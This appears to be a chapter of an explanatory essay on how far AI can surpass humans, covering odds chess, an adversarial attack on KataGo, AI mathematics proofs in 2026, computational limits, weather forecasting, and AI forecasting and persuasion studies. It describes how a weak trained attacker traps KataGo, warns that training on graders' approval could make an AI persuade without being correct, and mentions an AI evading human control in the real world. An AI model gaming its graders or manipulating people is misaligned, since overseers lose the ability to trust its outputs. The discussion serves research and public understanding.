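In March 2024, Leela played the grandmaster David Navara without one of its knights and lost 3–7. Its developers then trained a version for odds games. Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that this version, again playing without a knight, beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman with 14 wins, two draws and two losses. The training mattered because a normal program assumes that its opponent plays as well as it does. Without a knight, it would rate every move as losing and have little basis for choosing a confusing position over a simple one.

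The table lists some matches since then. Time means the human player's starting time, not counting the seconds added for each move. The slow match against Joel Benjamin comes from VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*. The two matches against Nakamura come from *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* by Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the odds programs on his own computers.

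| Leela plays without | Opponent | Time | Score, Leela first |
|---|---|---|---|
| a knight | Nakamura | a few minutes | 14–2 |
| a knight | Benjamin, aged 60 and a former US champion | 60 minutes | 3.5–4.5 |
| a rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes | 9.5–4.5 |
| a rook | 17 players, average rating 2166 | 90 minutes | 22–9 |
| a queen, with the opponent missing a knight | Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best fast players | 3 minutes | 14–20 |

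The games with 90 minutes on the clock took place in November 2025. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela beat humans by keeping the position as complicated as it could until they overlooked something. A program checked the moves afterwards, and every human who won had an accuracy of at least 97%, while some who lost had 90 to 92%. Many of the players were teenagers who were probably better than their ratings, so the result may understate how well Leela did.

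Xiong was playing for $300, which Kaufman had offered to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 games in a row. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that no other grandmaster or international master who tried managed even an equal score with three minutes plus one second a move. Kaufman expects Leela's results to get noticeably worse with every minute added to the clock.

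Without a rook, Leela also did much better in fast games than in slow ones. It performed at 2909 in three-minute games against grandmasters from the world's top 50, but at 2321 in the slow games in Jerusalem. Kaufman estimates that in slow games, Leela would be an even match for a player rated about 2600 if it started without a knight, and about 2400 if it started without a rook. Leela's normal rating is around 3600, so a knight is worth very roughly a thousand rating points.

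So a large enough advantage in skill can make up for a serious shortage of resources, but only because the opponent makes mistakes. A perfect player with an extra rook would win every time. The humans did best when they made the game simpler or slower. Benjamin won his first two games by locking the pawns together, which left Leela little room to create complications. Someone facing a much cleverer opponent in another field might try the same approach, if the situation allowed it.

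### Superhuman programs that lose to bad players

In 2022, researchers trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program. The attacker plays so badly that amateurs can beat it, yet it won 97% of its games against one version of KataGo. It gets KataGo to form a closed ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe until it is too late to save the ring. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022).

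A novice can learn to avoid the trap within minutes, but it has been hard to train the programs to do the same. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. In the first, KataGo's developer had added examples of the trap to its training. This stopped the original attacker, but a newly trained one still won 56% of its games even when KataGo searched very deeply. The second defence was nine rounds of training against ever newer attackers. Another new attacker then won 81% of its games at a moderate search depth, after using less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the defence. The third defence, a program with a different type of neural network, fell for the trap as well.

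A single rating can't express this kind of weakness. Under Elo, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C even more often. But KataGo beats the amateurs, the amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that plays only itself gains little from exploring strange positions. If they are right, other AI systems trained mainly against copies of themselves may have similar gaps, however good their average results are.

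### What carries over to other fields

The most general lesson is that programs did not stop improving at human level. People had studied chess and Go for centuries, some of them full-time from childhood, and programs still far surpassed them. Nothing in the rules of either game limits play to the level of the human champion, and it is hard to see why the laws of physics or biology would set a similar limit in other fields. This counts against the view that experts in a mature field must already be close to the best possible.

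The size of the gap in one field doesn't predict its size in another. Checkers left almost no room above the best human, while chess left several hundred rating points, although both have simple rules and a long tradition of expert play. Nobody could have worked out this difference just from watching humans play each other. We need separate evidence to tell how much room is left in a field such as politics or medicine.

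The speed carries over only to fields where practice is as easy to get. Stockfish's developers accept a change to the program only after it passes a test, usually of tens of thousands of games, and they have run over ten billion such games. Each test game follows exactly the same rules as a real one, so a program that wins in testing will also win in a tournament. Drug developers have no simulation of a patient that is this accurate. Many other tasks lack a clear score. Ord notes that much of AI's recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and he thinks performance may level off where there is no such check.

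Chess and Go have fixed rules, so they can lead us to underestimate or overestimate an AI's advantage in the real world. A chess player who starts without a rook can't buy another one, recruit help or persuade the opponent to resign, while a clever AI in the real world might find a way to do the equivalent. But its opponents could also refuse to play, change the rules or switch off the machine.

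## Mathematics and the problems no algorithm solves quickly

Mathematicians need no laboratory, patients or building site, so their work rarely has to wait for physical processes. As in chess, a computer can often check the result. But mathematicians can always find a harder problem, so mathematics can't run out of room for improvement as games between top chess programs have. In mid-2025, AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for schoolchildren, according to Fortune (2026). About a year later, they were settling questions that professionals had failed to answer for decades.

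### What AI proved in 2026

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A square grid does well because the same distances recur in it, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. Specifically, he expected the number of pairs to grow more slowly than *n*^(1+*ε*) for every fixed *ε* above zero. Mathematicians tried to prove this for 80 years. Science News' *AI cracked an Erdős math problem. Now experts want guardrails* reports that in May 2026 researchers at OpenAI gave the conjecture to an unreleased model and left it to work unattended, and that the model disproved it.

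The model started from Erdős's grid. Each grid point can stand for a complex number with whole-number parts, and the way such numbers factor into primes explains why some distances occur so often. The model instead used richer number systems with many more dimensions, then projected the points onto the plane. Nine mathematicians checked and simplified the argument (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*), and one of them, Will Sawin, explained why people had probably missed it. The natural way to generalise the grid is to fix one richer number system and take ever larger regions of it. That gives exactly Erdős's old count, so nothing suggests that the choice of number system matters. The model let the number system grow while keeping the region small. In the simplified proof the exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed excess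 disproves the conjecture. Human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to send each point of a space to another point. It held that if such a map is reversible in the neighbourhood of every point, it must be reversible as a whole. Mathematicians had worked on it for 87 years, by the count in Aragon's *One Tiny Map*, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a counterexample in July 2026:

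*F*(*x*, *y*, *z*) = ((1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*), *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*), 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*)

Anyone can check by hand that the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so the starting point can't be determined from the result. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the model Claude Fable with work leading to the map. Other people had verified the map by the next morning.

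The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, is about puzzles with many rules. Each rule links two unknowns, and choosing a value for one leaves exactly one permitted value for the other. If all the rules can hold at once, the puzzle is easy, because a solver can pick a value for one unknown, follow the rules from there, and try the next value if that fails. But Khot conjectured that, with enough possible values, distinguishing a puzzle in which 99% of the rules can hold from one in which not even 1% can is as hard as solving any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check.

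Dor Minzer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had worked on related problems for seven years when he heard in September that OpenAI might have a proof. According to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), he and two doctoral students had already proved a weaker version, and they put a 95-page paper online within three days. OpenAI published a proof of the full conjecture on 6 October, with hundreds of other results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave one model roughly 4,000 problems, and that each result took about three hours of computing on average. For most of them, people did almost nothing beyond writing the prompt. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts and corrected 14 more because of a sign error.

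On 20 November, Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He said, perhaps as a joke, that it was more than 250,000 pages long. Within days, people had cut the computer-checkable version to 76,000 lines, and leading mathematicians were beginning to understand the proof, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*.

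A five-page proof settled the invariant subspace problem on 2 December. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every well-behaved linear transformation of an infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of that space into itself, as a turning globe keeps its axis in place. An internal Anthropic model built a counterexample, and the company's researchers confirmed it, according to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

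### New ideas or a wider search

After the unit distance result, several mathematicians thought the model had succeeded mostly through persistence and wide knowledge of existing mathematics. Thomas Bloom, who had put the problem on a top-ten list of Erdős problems a month earlier, concluded that to find the same disproof, a good mathematician would have had to spend a long time on the problem, try seriously to disprove something Erdős believed, expect other number systems to help, and know an advanced branch of number theory well enough to complete the argument. Melanie Matchett Wood believes a group of suitable experts could have found the counterexample in about the time they spent reading the model's version. But nobody had a reason to assemble them until that version existed. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that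 nobody saw coming", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*.

Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, suggested a way to make the question more precise. Suppose an expert gets hints about a proof in the form of yes-or-no answers, such as whether to look for a proof or a counterexample. An expert who needs *k* of them could also do without and try all 2^*k* combinations. If the remaining work takes a time *t*, the proof's difficulty is roughly

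2^*k* + *t*

On this measure, wide search alone helps only a little. If a machine can try a thousand times as many combinations as a person, it needs only about ten fewer hints.

Gowers guessed that the unit distance disproof needed few hints: first to look for a counterexample, then to generalise the best known construction, and then to try number systems of increasing size. He thought Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a closely related theorem would have needed many more, because it used several surprising ideas. He was relieved that the model had only found a counterexample, but he bet that AI would soon solve many problems that people couldn't dismiss as easier than they had looked.

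The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture seems to be one of these. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards such a proof for her whole career. Her husband Scott Aaronson quotes her first impressions in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She found that the proof uses a completely new code, a way of writing information so that errors show up, unlike either of the two codes specialists would have expected. She called it "alien craziness". This is much better evidence of a new idea than the unit distance result, because nobody could have found the code by looking up existing methods.

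The Jacobian counterexample is harder to classify. Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, explained in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) why blind search was very unlikely to find it. For the map to be reversible near every point, 1,329 terms have to cancel, but each of the map's three polynomials has at most 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao also showed that the formula is based on a simple idea. A cubic polynomial is usually the product of three linear ones, so it can be split into a linear and a quadratic factor in three ways. The map in effect multiplies such factors together, so three different points give the same result. Near any one of them, it remains clear which factor is which, so the map is reversible there.

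#### Whether people can follow the proofs

Tao's account shows that people can sometimes gain a good understanding of a result within days, even if they would never have found it. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that human researchers also built on the unit distance disproof, adapting its technique within a week to disprove another major conjecture.

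The October proofs were much harder to understand. The day after OpenAI's release, Aaronson wrote that apparently almost none of them had been understood by anyone yet. Many came with a version for Lean, a program that checks every logical step, so mathematicians could be confident that a theorem was true without knowing why. Moshkovitz couldn't read the Unique Games paper without help from AI, and she suspects that a more natural proof exists. If she is right, people might eventually follow the result easily. Nobody knows yet how many of the October proofs have a short explanation that the model didn't give.

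### How far ahead AI is

AI is far faster than human specialists on the problems it can solve. The average of three hours probably makes the model look faster than it is, since it failed on most of the 4,000 problems. But even if each failure also took three hours, the total would be 12,000 hours for 372 groups of related results, or about 32 hours per group. Specialists had failed to solve many of these problems for decades.

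To pass Genewein and colleagues' test for superintelligence, a system must outdo tens of thousands of experts who work for ten years. In *New Math from OpenAI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the October release solved 90 problems from one list of the 500 most important in mathematics. The whole profession had failed to solve them in a much longer time. So AI may already have passed something like that test for solving stated problems in pure mathematics, but to count as superintelligent it would still have to do as well at nearly everything else.

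But mathematicians do more than solve stated problems. A mathematician writing in Nautilus' *From Solving to "Digesting"* gives the example of compressed sensing, which lets doctors make a good MRI image from far fewer scans. Its inventors first had to ask whether this was possible, and he doubts that current AI would have thought to ask. This is one person's judgement about an untested case, and Gowers expects AI to become good at asking questions and building theories too.

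In some projects, people still supplied the decisive idea. Two Microsoft researchers used AI agents to prove the KLS conjecture, which had been open since 1995. It states that the best flat cut through a shape in many dimensions is always within a constant factor of the best curved one. The agents helped explore over a hundred approaches and find a promising criterion. The researchers then noticed that they could apply it repeatedly, improving the estimate each time. AI working alone with a similar budget failed, according to the Russian article *ИИ помог доказать 31-летнюю математическую гипотезу многомерной геометрии* (2026).

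Most mathematicians had not handed their research over to AI by the summer, either. Epoch AI's *AI in math* shows that a quarter of the mathematics preprints posted in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, but only 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. Abhishek Saha, a professor in London, compared the best models in his area to a solid, tireless doctoral student. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July, expected far more. He said in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* that AI would very shortly be "robustly superhuman" at what professional mathematicians do. The results since then fit Tsimerman's forecast better than Saha's comparison.

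Several famous problems remain open. The Jacobian conjecture is unresolved in two dimensions. OpenAI has announced a proof that the equations behind the strong nuclear force define a consistent theory. But *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a post on a physics blog, points out that the announcement doesn't mention the other half of the prize problem, the "mass gap", which would explain why the theory has no particles of arbitrarily small mass. The best-known open problem is whether P equals NP.

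A system that solved every problem on today's lists could still be far from the best possible mathematician. In chess, frequent draws suggest that the best programs are close to perfect play, but mathematics has no similar sign.

### Whether AI can outgrow its teachers

These results also bear on an old argument that AI can't become much better than people. A language model learns by predicting the next word in texts that people wrote, and the better it predicts, the more closely it imitates them. A perfect imitator of the best mathematician would be only as good as that mathematician, so on this argument, more training on human work should bring AI up to human level but no higher.

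The argument has a gap even for a pure imitator, because no single person wrote all the texts. A model can combine one author's number theory with another's geometry, as in the unit distance disproof. Predicting a text can also take more skill than writing it. A chemist can read an experiment's result off an instrument and write it down, but a model needs to understand the chemistry to predict that result.

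Training against checkable answers removes the dependence on human examples more thoroughly. It works roughly like this.

1. The model writes many attempted solutions to a problem.
2. A program checks them, for example by comparing the final answers or running the proofs through Lean.
3. Training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely in future.
4. The improved model moves on to harder problems.

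No person needs to know the solution in advance, so a human teacher's ability no longer limits the AI. AlphaZero learned chess this way, from the results of its own games. Genewein and colleagues think that material AI generates for itself may also make up for a shortage of human text.

The method needs some successes to learn from. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working, a thousand attempts will produce at least one success 63% of the time. If the chance is one in a billion, a thousand attempts will almost certainly all fail, and the model will learn nothing. It therefore helps to have problems of gradually increasing difficulty, and mathematicians and programmers have many of them.

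Training works much less well where nobody can check the answer. Defector's *What Gets Left Out Of Math's New Era?* argues that AI's abilities in a profession depend heavily on whether its questions have clear right answers. The Unique Games paper shows the same unevenness within a single piece of work. Its logic, which a computer can check, was correct, but its explanation, which only a reader can judge, was dreadful. This is what one would expect if training caused the difference, though one example can't prove that it did.

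People can grade the answers instead, and the model can still exceed them somewhat, because recognising a good explanation is often easier than writing one. But the model then learns to do whatever the graders approve of. Wood warns that convincing people it has a proof will often be easier for AI than finding a correct one. If graders can't tell the difference, more training could make the model more persuasive without making it better at mathematics.

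Experiments can also serve as a check, but they are slow. An OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, without finding a realistic quantum theory of gravity. A proof can show that a physical theory is consistent, but physicists need measurements to show that it describes our universe. Even in mathematics, Lean checks only that a proof establishes the statement someone entered, so a person still has to make sure that statement is the one mathematicians want proved.

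### How exponential growth limits any solver

A mind far better than ours might still face problems that take too many steps to solve. Computer scientists use P for the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as *n*² or *n*³. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. Every problem in P is also in NP, but no one knows whether the two classes are the same. If they are, every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

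A standard example is 3-SAT. It has *n* variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to find values that meet every condition. A computer can easily check a proposed answer by going down the list, but there are 2ⁿ possible answers. The table shows how long a computer would need to try them all at a billion a second, compared with a method that takes *n*³ steps at the same speed.

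| Variables | Trying every answer | A method with *n*³ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | a thousandth of a second | 8 millionths of a second |
| 40 | 18 minutes | 64 millionths of a second |
| 60 | 37 years | a fifth of a thousandth of a second |
| 100 | 40 trillion years | a thousandth of a second |

A computer a thousand times as fast could handle only 10 more variables in the same time, and one a million times as fast only 20 more. Even the best hardware that physics allows would not change this much. A superintelligence would need a better method to solve large cases, and whether one exists is a mathematical fact that its intelligence can't change.

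Many problems, such as 3-SAT, are NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. If P and NP differ, no intelligence can find a method that solves every case of an NP-hard problem quickly.

#### One barrier falls and another holds

In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger claim than P ≠ NP. It states that in the worst cases of 3-SAT, each added variable multiplies the necessary work by at least some fixed factor above 1. Researchers relied on it for 27 years to argue that many other problems were also hard. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it. Anthropic reported that an internal model had found the core of the company's algorithm without human input.

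The number of steps still grows very quickly, but each added variable now multiplies it by a factor that gets closer to 1 as the puzzle gets larger. As an illustration, suppose a method took 2^√*n* steps for a puzzle with *n* variables, which is not the actual speed of the new algorithms. A puzzle with 100 variables would take about a thousand steps and one with 900 about a billion, but one with 10,000 would still take more than 10³⁰.

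The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture had confirmed a different barrier three weeks earlier. One consequence concerns dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A known fast method always gets at least 87.8% of the best possible number, and the proof implies that guaranteeing even 88% in every case is NP-hard. So if P and NP differ, even a superintelligence can't offer a fast method with that guarantee, and the guarantee human researchers achieved decades ago is already about as good as a fast method's can be.

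Twyman's *Another AI Breakthrough* gives two reactions to the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, thinks his colleagues should now take the possibility that P equals NP more seriously. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, still thinks P and NP probably differ. Williams's point is reasonable, because one reason to believe these problems were hard was that many clever people had failed to find fast methods for them, and the same kind of evidence had supported the refuted hypothesis. Only a proved limit is certain to apply to every future AI, since a suspected one may just reflect what people have been able to find.

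### Why the hardest cases often don't matter

Even a proved limit of this kind concerns the worst cases. If a problem is NP-hard and P differs from NP, every fast method must fail on some puzzles, but a fast method may still solve nearly all the puzzles anyone wants to solve. Engineers who check chip designs routinely solve puzzles like 3-SAT with hundreds of thousands of variables, far too many to try every answer. They can do this because real designs have a regular structure that a program can exploit.

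Computer scientists have proved that the time needed to play perfect chess grows exponentially with the size of the board, whether or not P equals NP. Stockfish still beats every human because it only has to play better than its opponent, and people can't play perfectly either.

AI has little room to improve on a hard task if people already perform close to the optimum. If human planners run a delivery network at 90% of the best possible efficiency, no AI could deliver more than 11% extra with the same lorries. That limit would be the same if the best plan were easy to find. An NP-hard problem on which people reach only 40% of the optimum leaves far more room, provided that good solutions to the actual cases can be found.

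Encryption is an important exception, because its designers look for problems whose typical cases are hard. Encryption that resisted attack only in rare cases would be useless. A proof that P differs from NP would guarantee only that some hard cases exist, which is not enough to show that an encryption scheme is safe. Whether a superintelligence could break today's encryption therefore remains a separate question.

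### Questions no program can always answer

Some problems have no general method of solution, however much time a computer has. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. If such a test existed, a programmer could write a program that applies the test to itself and does the opposite, running forever if the test predicts that it will stop and stopping otherwise, so the test would be wrong about that program.

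The argument doesn't depend on how clever the test is, so it applies to any AI that runs on a computer. It rules out a single method that gives the right answer for every program. An AI could still find the answer for a particular program, and most programs that people write are much easier to analyse than the one in Turing's proof. An AI could be far better than any engineer at finding bugs and still be unable to guarantee an answer for every program.

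Mathematical proof has a related limit. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that if a list of axioms is consistent, usable by a computer and rich enough for ordinary arithmetic, some true statements can't be proved from it. A human or AI mathematician can add a new axiom to settle one of these statements, but the longer list still leaves others open. Someone also has to decide whether to believe the new axiom. Proof-checking software such as Lean can't check that, because it only shows what follows from the axioms it is given.

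## Predicting weather and events, and persuading people

Exponential growth limits weather forecasters too, because it magnifies small errors in their measurements. Meteorologists know the equations that govern the atmosphere, and supercomputers solve them well enough to forecast several days ahead. But every forecast starts from measurements of the current weather, which are never exact.

### How small errors ruin a forecast

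In 1961 the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz reran part of a weather simulation. He started from the middle and typed in 0.506 from a printout, although the computer had been working with 0.506127. The new run followed the old one for a while, then drifted away until it no longer resembled it. Mathematicians call a system chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially like this.

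Suppose an error of size *e*₀ doubles every *d* days, and a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches *E*. The number of days for which the forecast stays useful is

*t* = *d* log₂(*E*/*e*₀)

The table assumes that errors double every day and a half and that a temperature forecast is useless once it is 10 °C off.

| Error at the start | Forecast stays useful for |
|---|---|
| 0.1 °C | 10 days |
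| 0.01 °C | 15 days |
| 0.001 °C | 20 days |
| 0.00001 °C | 30 days |

Each additional five days of forecast requires measurements ten times as fine, everywhere in the atmosphere at once. A smarter forecaster couldn't get around this, because the example already assumes a perfect calculation.

By this formula, enough precision would still allow a forecast of any length. Lorenz argued in 1969 that the real atmosphere is less generous. Errors about a gust of wind grow much faster than errors about a storm, and they spread from small swirls of air to larger ones. Each time the size of the swirls halves, an error needs only about 0.63 times as long to spread to swirls twice as large. If the last step, up to the largest weather systems, takes five days, the one before it takes 3.1 days, the one before that takes two, and so on. However many steps there are, the total never exceeds

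5/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days

The five days are only an assumption, but they show why finer measurements eventually stop helping. Measuring the air at every centimetre instead of every kilometre would extend the forecast by only an hour or so.

Meteorologists usually put the limit for predicting day-to-day weather at about two weeks. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues reached a similar figure with detailed simulations in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019). Forecasts at the time were useful for about ten days, and they found that cutting the errors in the starting conditions to a tenth of their size would extend this by up to five days.

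### AI weather models and the two-week limit

AI weather models learn from records of past weather instead of solving the equations of atmospheric physics. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, learned from nearly forty years of records. It makes a ten-day forecast in under a minute, and it beat the leading physics-based system on about 90% of the quantities its developers compared. GraphCast improves the calculation, but it still depends on the same imperfect measurements as physics-based systems.

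In *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model* (2025), P. Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim used GraphCast to challenge the two-week limit on weather forecasts. For dates throughout 2020, they adjusted the starting conditions until the forecasts matched the weather that followed as closely as possible. Errors after ten days fell by 86% on average, and the forecasts kept some skill for more than 30 days.

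Nobody could make such adjustments in advance, since they depend on knowing what happened next. The adjustments also partly compensated for GraphCast's mistakes. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, errors fell by only 21% at best.

These models may also be unreliable for testing the limit. Tobias Selz and George Craig showed in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2023) that very small errors grow far too slowly in Pangu-Weather. Taken at face value, its results would imply that weather has no limit of predictability. If GraphCast has the same flaw, its 30-day result is weak evidence about the real atmosphere.

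The physics of air therefore seems to limit forecasts of a particular day's weather to only about four or five days further ahead than the best we have now. Forecasters can still say months ahead that El Niño, a warming of the Pacific, will probably bring some region a wet winter, because a seasonal average doesn't depend on the path of each storm.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

Nobody has equations for politics, so nobody can calculate a similar limit for political forecasts. But Narayanan and Kapoor think people are already close to one. In *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)". They think this holds particularly for teams, and especially for people using "simple automated tools". They make the same prediction about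 "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

Their reason is that both tasks have a high "irreducible error", which no forecaster or persuader can avoid because the outcome is partly random. They admit that making the prediction precise takes some care. For instance, it isn't clear how much to allow for known human weaknesses such as impatience or giving probabilities that don't match how often things happen.

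A common way to score forecasts shows what irreducible error means. If something happens, count it as 1, and if it doesn't, count it as 0. The penalty is the squared difference between this number and the forecast. For an event with a true probability *p* and a forecast *f*, the average penalty is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

With a true probability of 70%, the first part is 0.21, and even a perfect forecaster incurs it. Someone who says 60% scores only 0.01 worse. On questions like this, a perfect forecaster would score only slightly better than a decent one, and it would take a great many questions to tell them apart.

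However, *p* depends on what the forecaster can find out. An election that looks like a coin toss in the national polls may look different to someone who has read every local newspaper. A minister's secret decision is predictable only to the minister. So part of the error that people can't currently avoid comes from missing information, and a machine that reads far more could reduce it.

People also differ a lot in how far ahead they can predict events. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which Barbara Mellers and colleagues looked at "superforecasters", the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. Superforecasters could tell what would and wouldn't happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. So ordinary forecasters are not near the limit, though superforecasters might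 be.

### AI against professional forecasters

The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) runs FutureEval, a series of tournaments in which AI bots and professional forecasters predict events in politics, science, health and technology. Nobody knows the answers when the forecasts come in, so the models can't have learned them in training. In February 2026 the professionals were still ahead, and Metaculus projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027.

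*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) mainly compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professionals. The score depends on the logarithms of the probabilities that the two teams gave to what happened. Zero means a tie, and if the professionals gave 61% and the bots 50%, the bots score about −20.

| Season | Bots' average score against the professionals | Statistically clear lead for the professionals |
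|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

The remaining gap of 0.26 points is tiny, but the test can't measure it precisely. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time. That implies an uncertainty of roughly six points in either direction, so either team might really be several points ahead. Even so, the bots clearly improved a great deal after mid-2025.

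Wilson reports that four of the ten professionals each beat every individual bot in the summer, and that professionals took six of the top ten places. They had taken nine in the spring. Combining more bots didn't help, since a team of all 274 scored −12.

Other comparisons look slightly better for AI. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, in a field of hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth. The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI systems had reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, its regularly updated set of questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, written for Telling the Future by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, explains that parity here means statistically indistinguishable results. It describes the tournament successes as more like exhibition results than strict head-to-head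 contests.

#### Profits on prediction markets

Some evidence comes from people who bet using AI forecasts. According to Hindustan Times, one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* also cites a company whose founder said its AI was beating the stock market by 25%, though the post says this could be luck.

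With fairly priced bets, the chance of turning $35 into $1.94 million would be at most one in 55,000, so luck is an unlikely explanation for one person picked in advance. But if a few hundred thousand people gambled that boldly, several would succeed, and we would hear about those. A trader can also profit by reading the news a minute before everyone else, which takes speed rather than foresight. The tournaments are better evidence because they also count the forecasters who did badly.

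#### How much room is left above the best forecasters

So far the prediction about forecasting has held, since AI has caught up with the best people but hasn't clearly passed them. We can't yet tell from this whether human level is the limit, because AI would also tie with people if it were on its way past them. Chess programs didn't slow down when they reached the level of the champions, but chess, unlike forecasting, has no irreducible error.

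There are some reasons to expect further progress. Telling the Future reports that an AI can do in half an hour research that would take the book's author a week. For one question, Preseen's bot read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. Some of the bots' faults look fairly easy to fix, such as being unable to open certain web pages. Others, such as overconfidence, are harder to correct, but people have them too.

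Developers can also let a bot practise on past events. They give it only documents from before an event, compare its forecast with what happened, and change its instructions. People can't practise this way on events they remember. The method works only if the underlying model didn't learn the outcome in training, so there are far fewer usable questions than chess games to practise on.

Averaging the forecasts of the professionals and the bots would help to settle whether the best forecasters are near the limit. If the average clearly beat both teams, each must still be making avoidable mistakes. If it didn't, there would be more reason to think that the remaining error was only noise.

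Tournaments mostly use questions that resolve within months, so they give little information about longer forecasts. Astral Codex Ten asked an AI forecaster whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040, and within five minutes it read several websites and gave a probability of 7%. Its reasoning looks sensible, but no one can score the forecast until 2040.

The best possible short-range political forecasts would probably be somewhat more accurate than those of the best human teams, mainly because machines can read so much more than people. They seem unlikely to be much more accurate for something like a close election, where the outcome may depend on a late scandal that has not begun. Noise would limit those forecasts, as it limits weather forecasts.

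### AI against debaters and canvassers

AI has surpassed people by more in persuasion than in forecasting. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

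The table shows how far each group of persuaders moved the participants, compared with a chat about something non-political.

| Persuaders | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
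| Leading AI models | about 13 |

The conditions favoured the debaters, who chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching may have helped a little, but the improvement was too small to rule out chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments did better than the average AI conversation, and the best of them reached an estimated 9.9 points.

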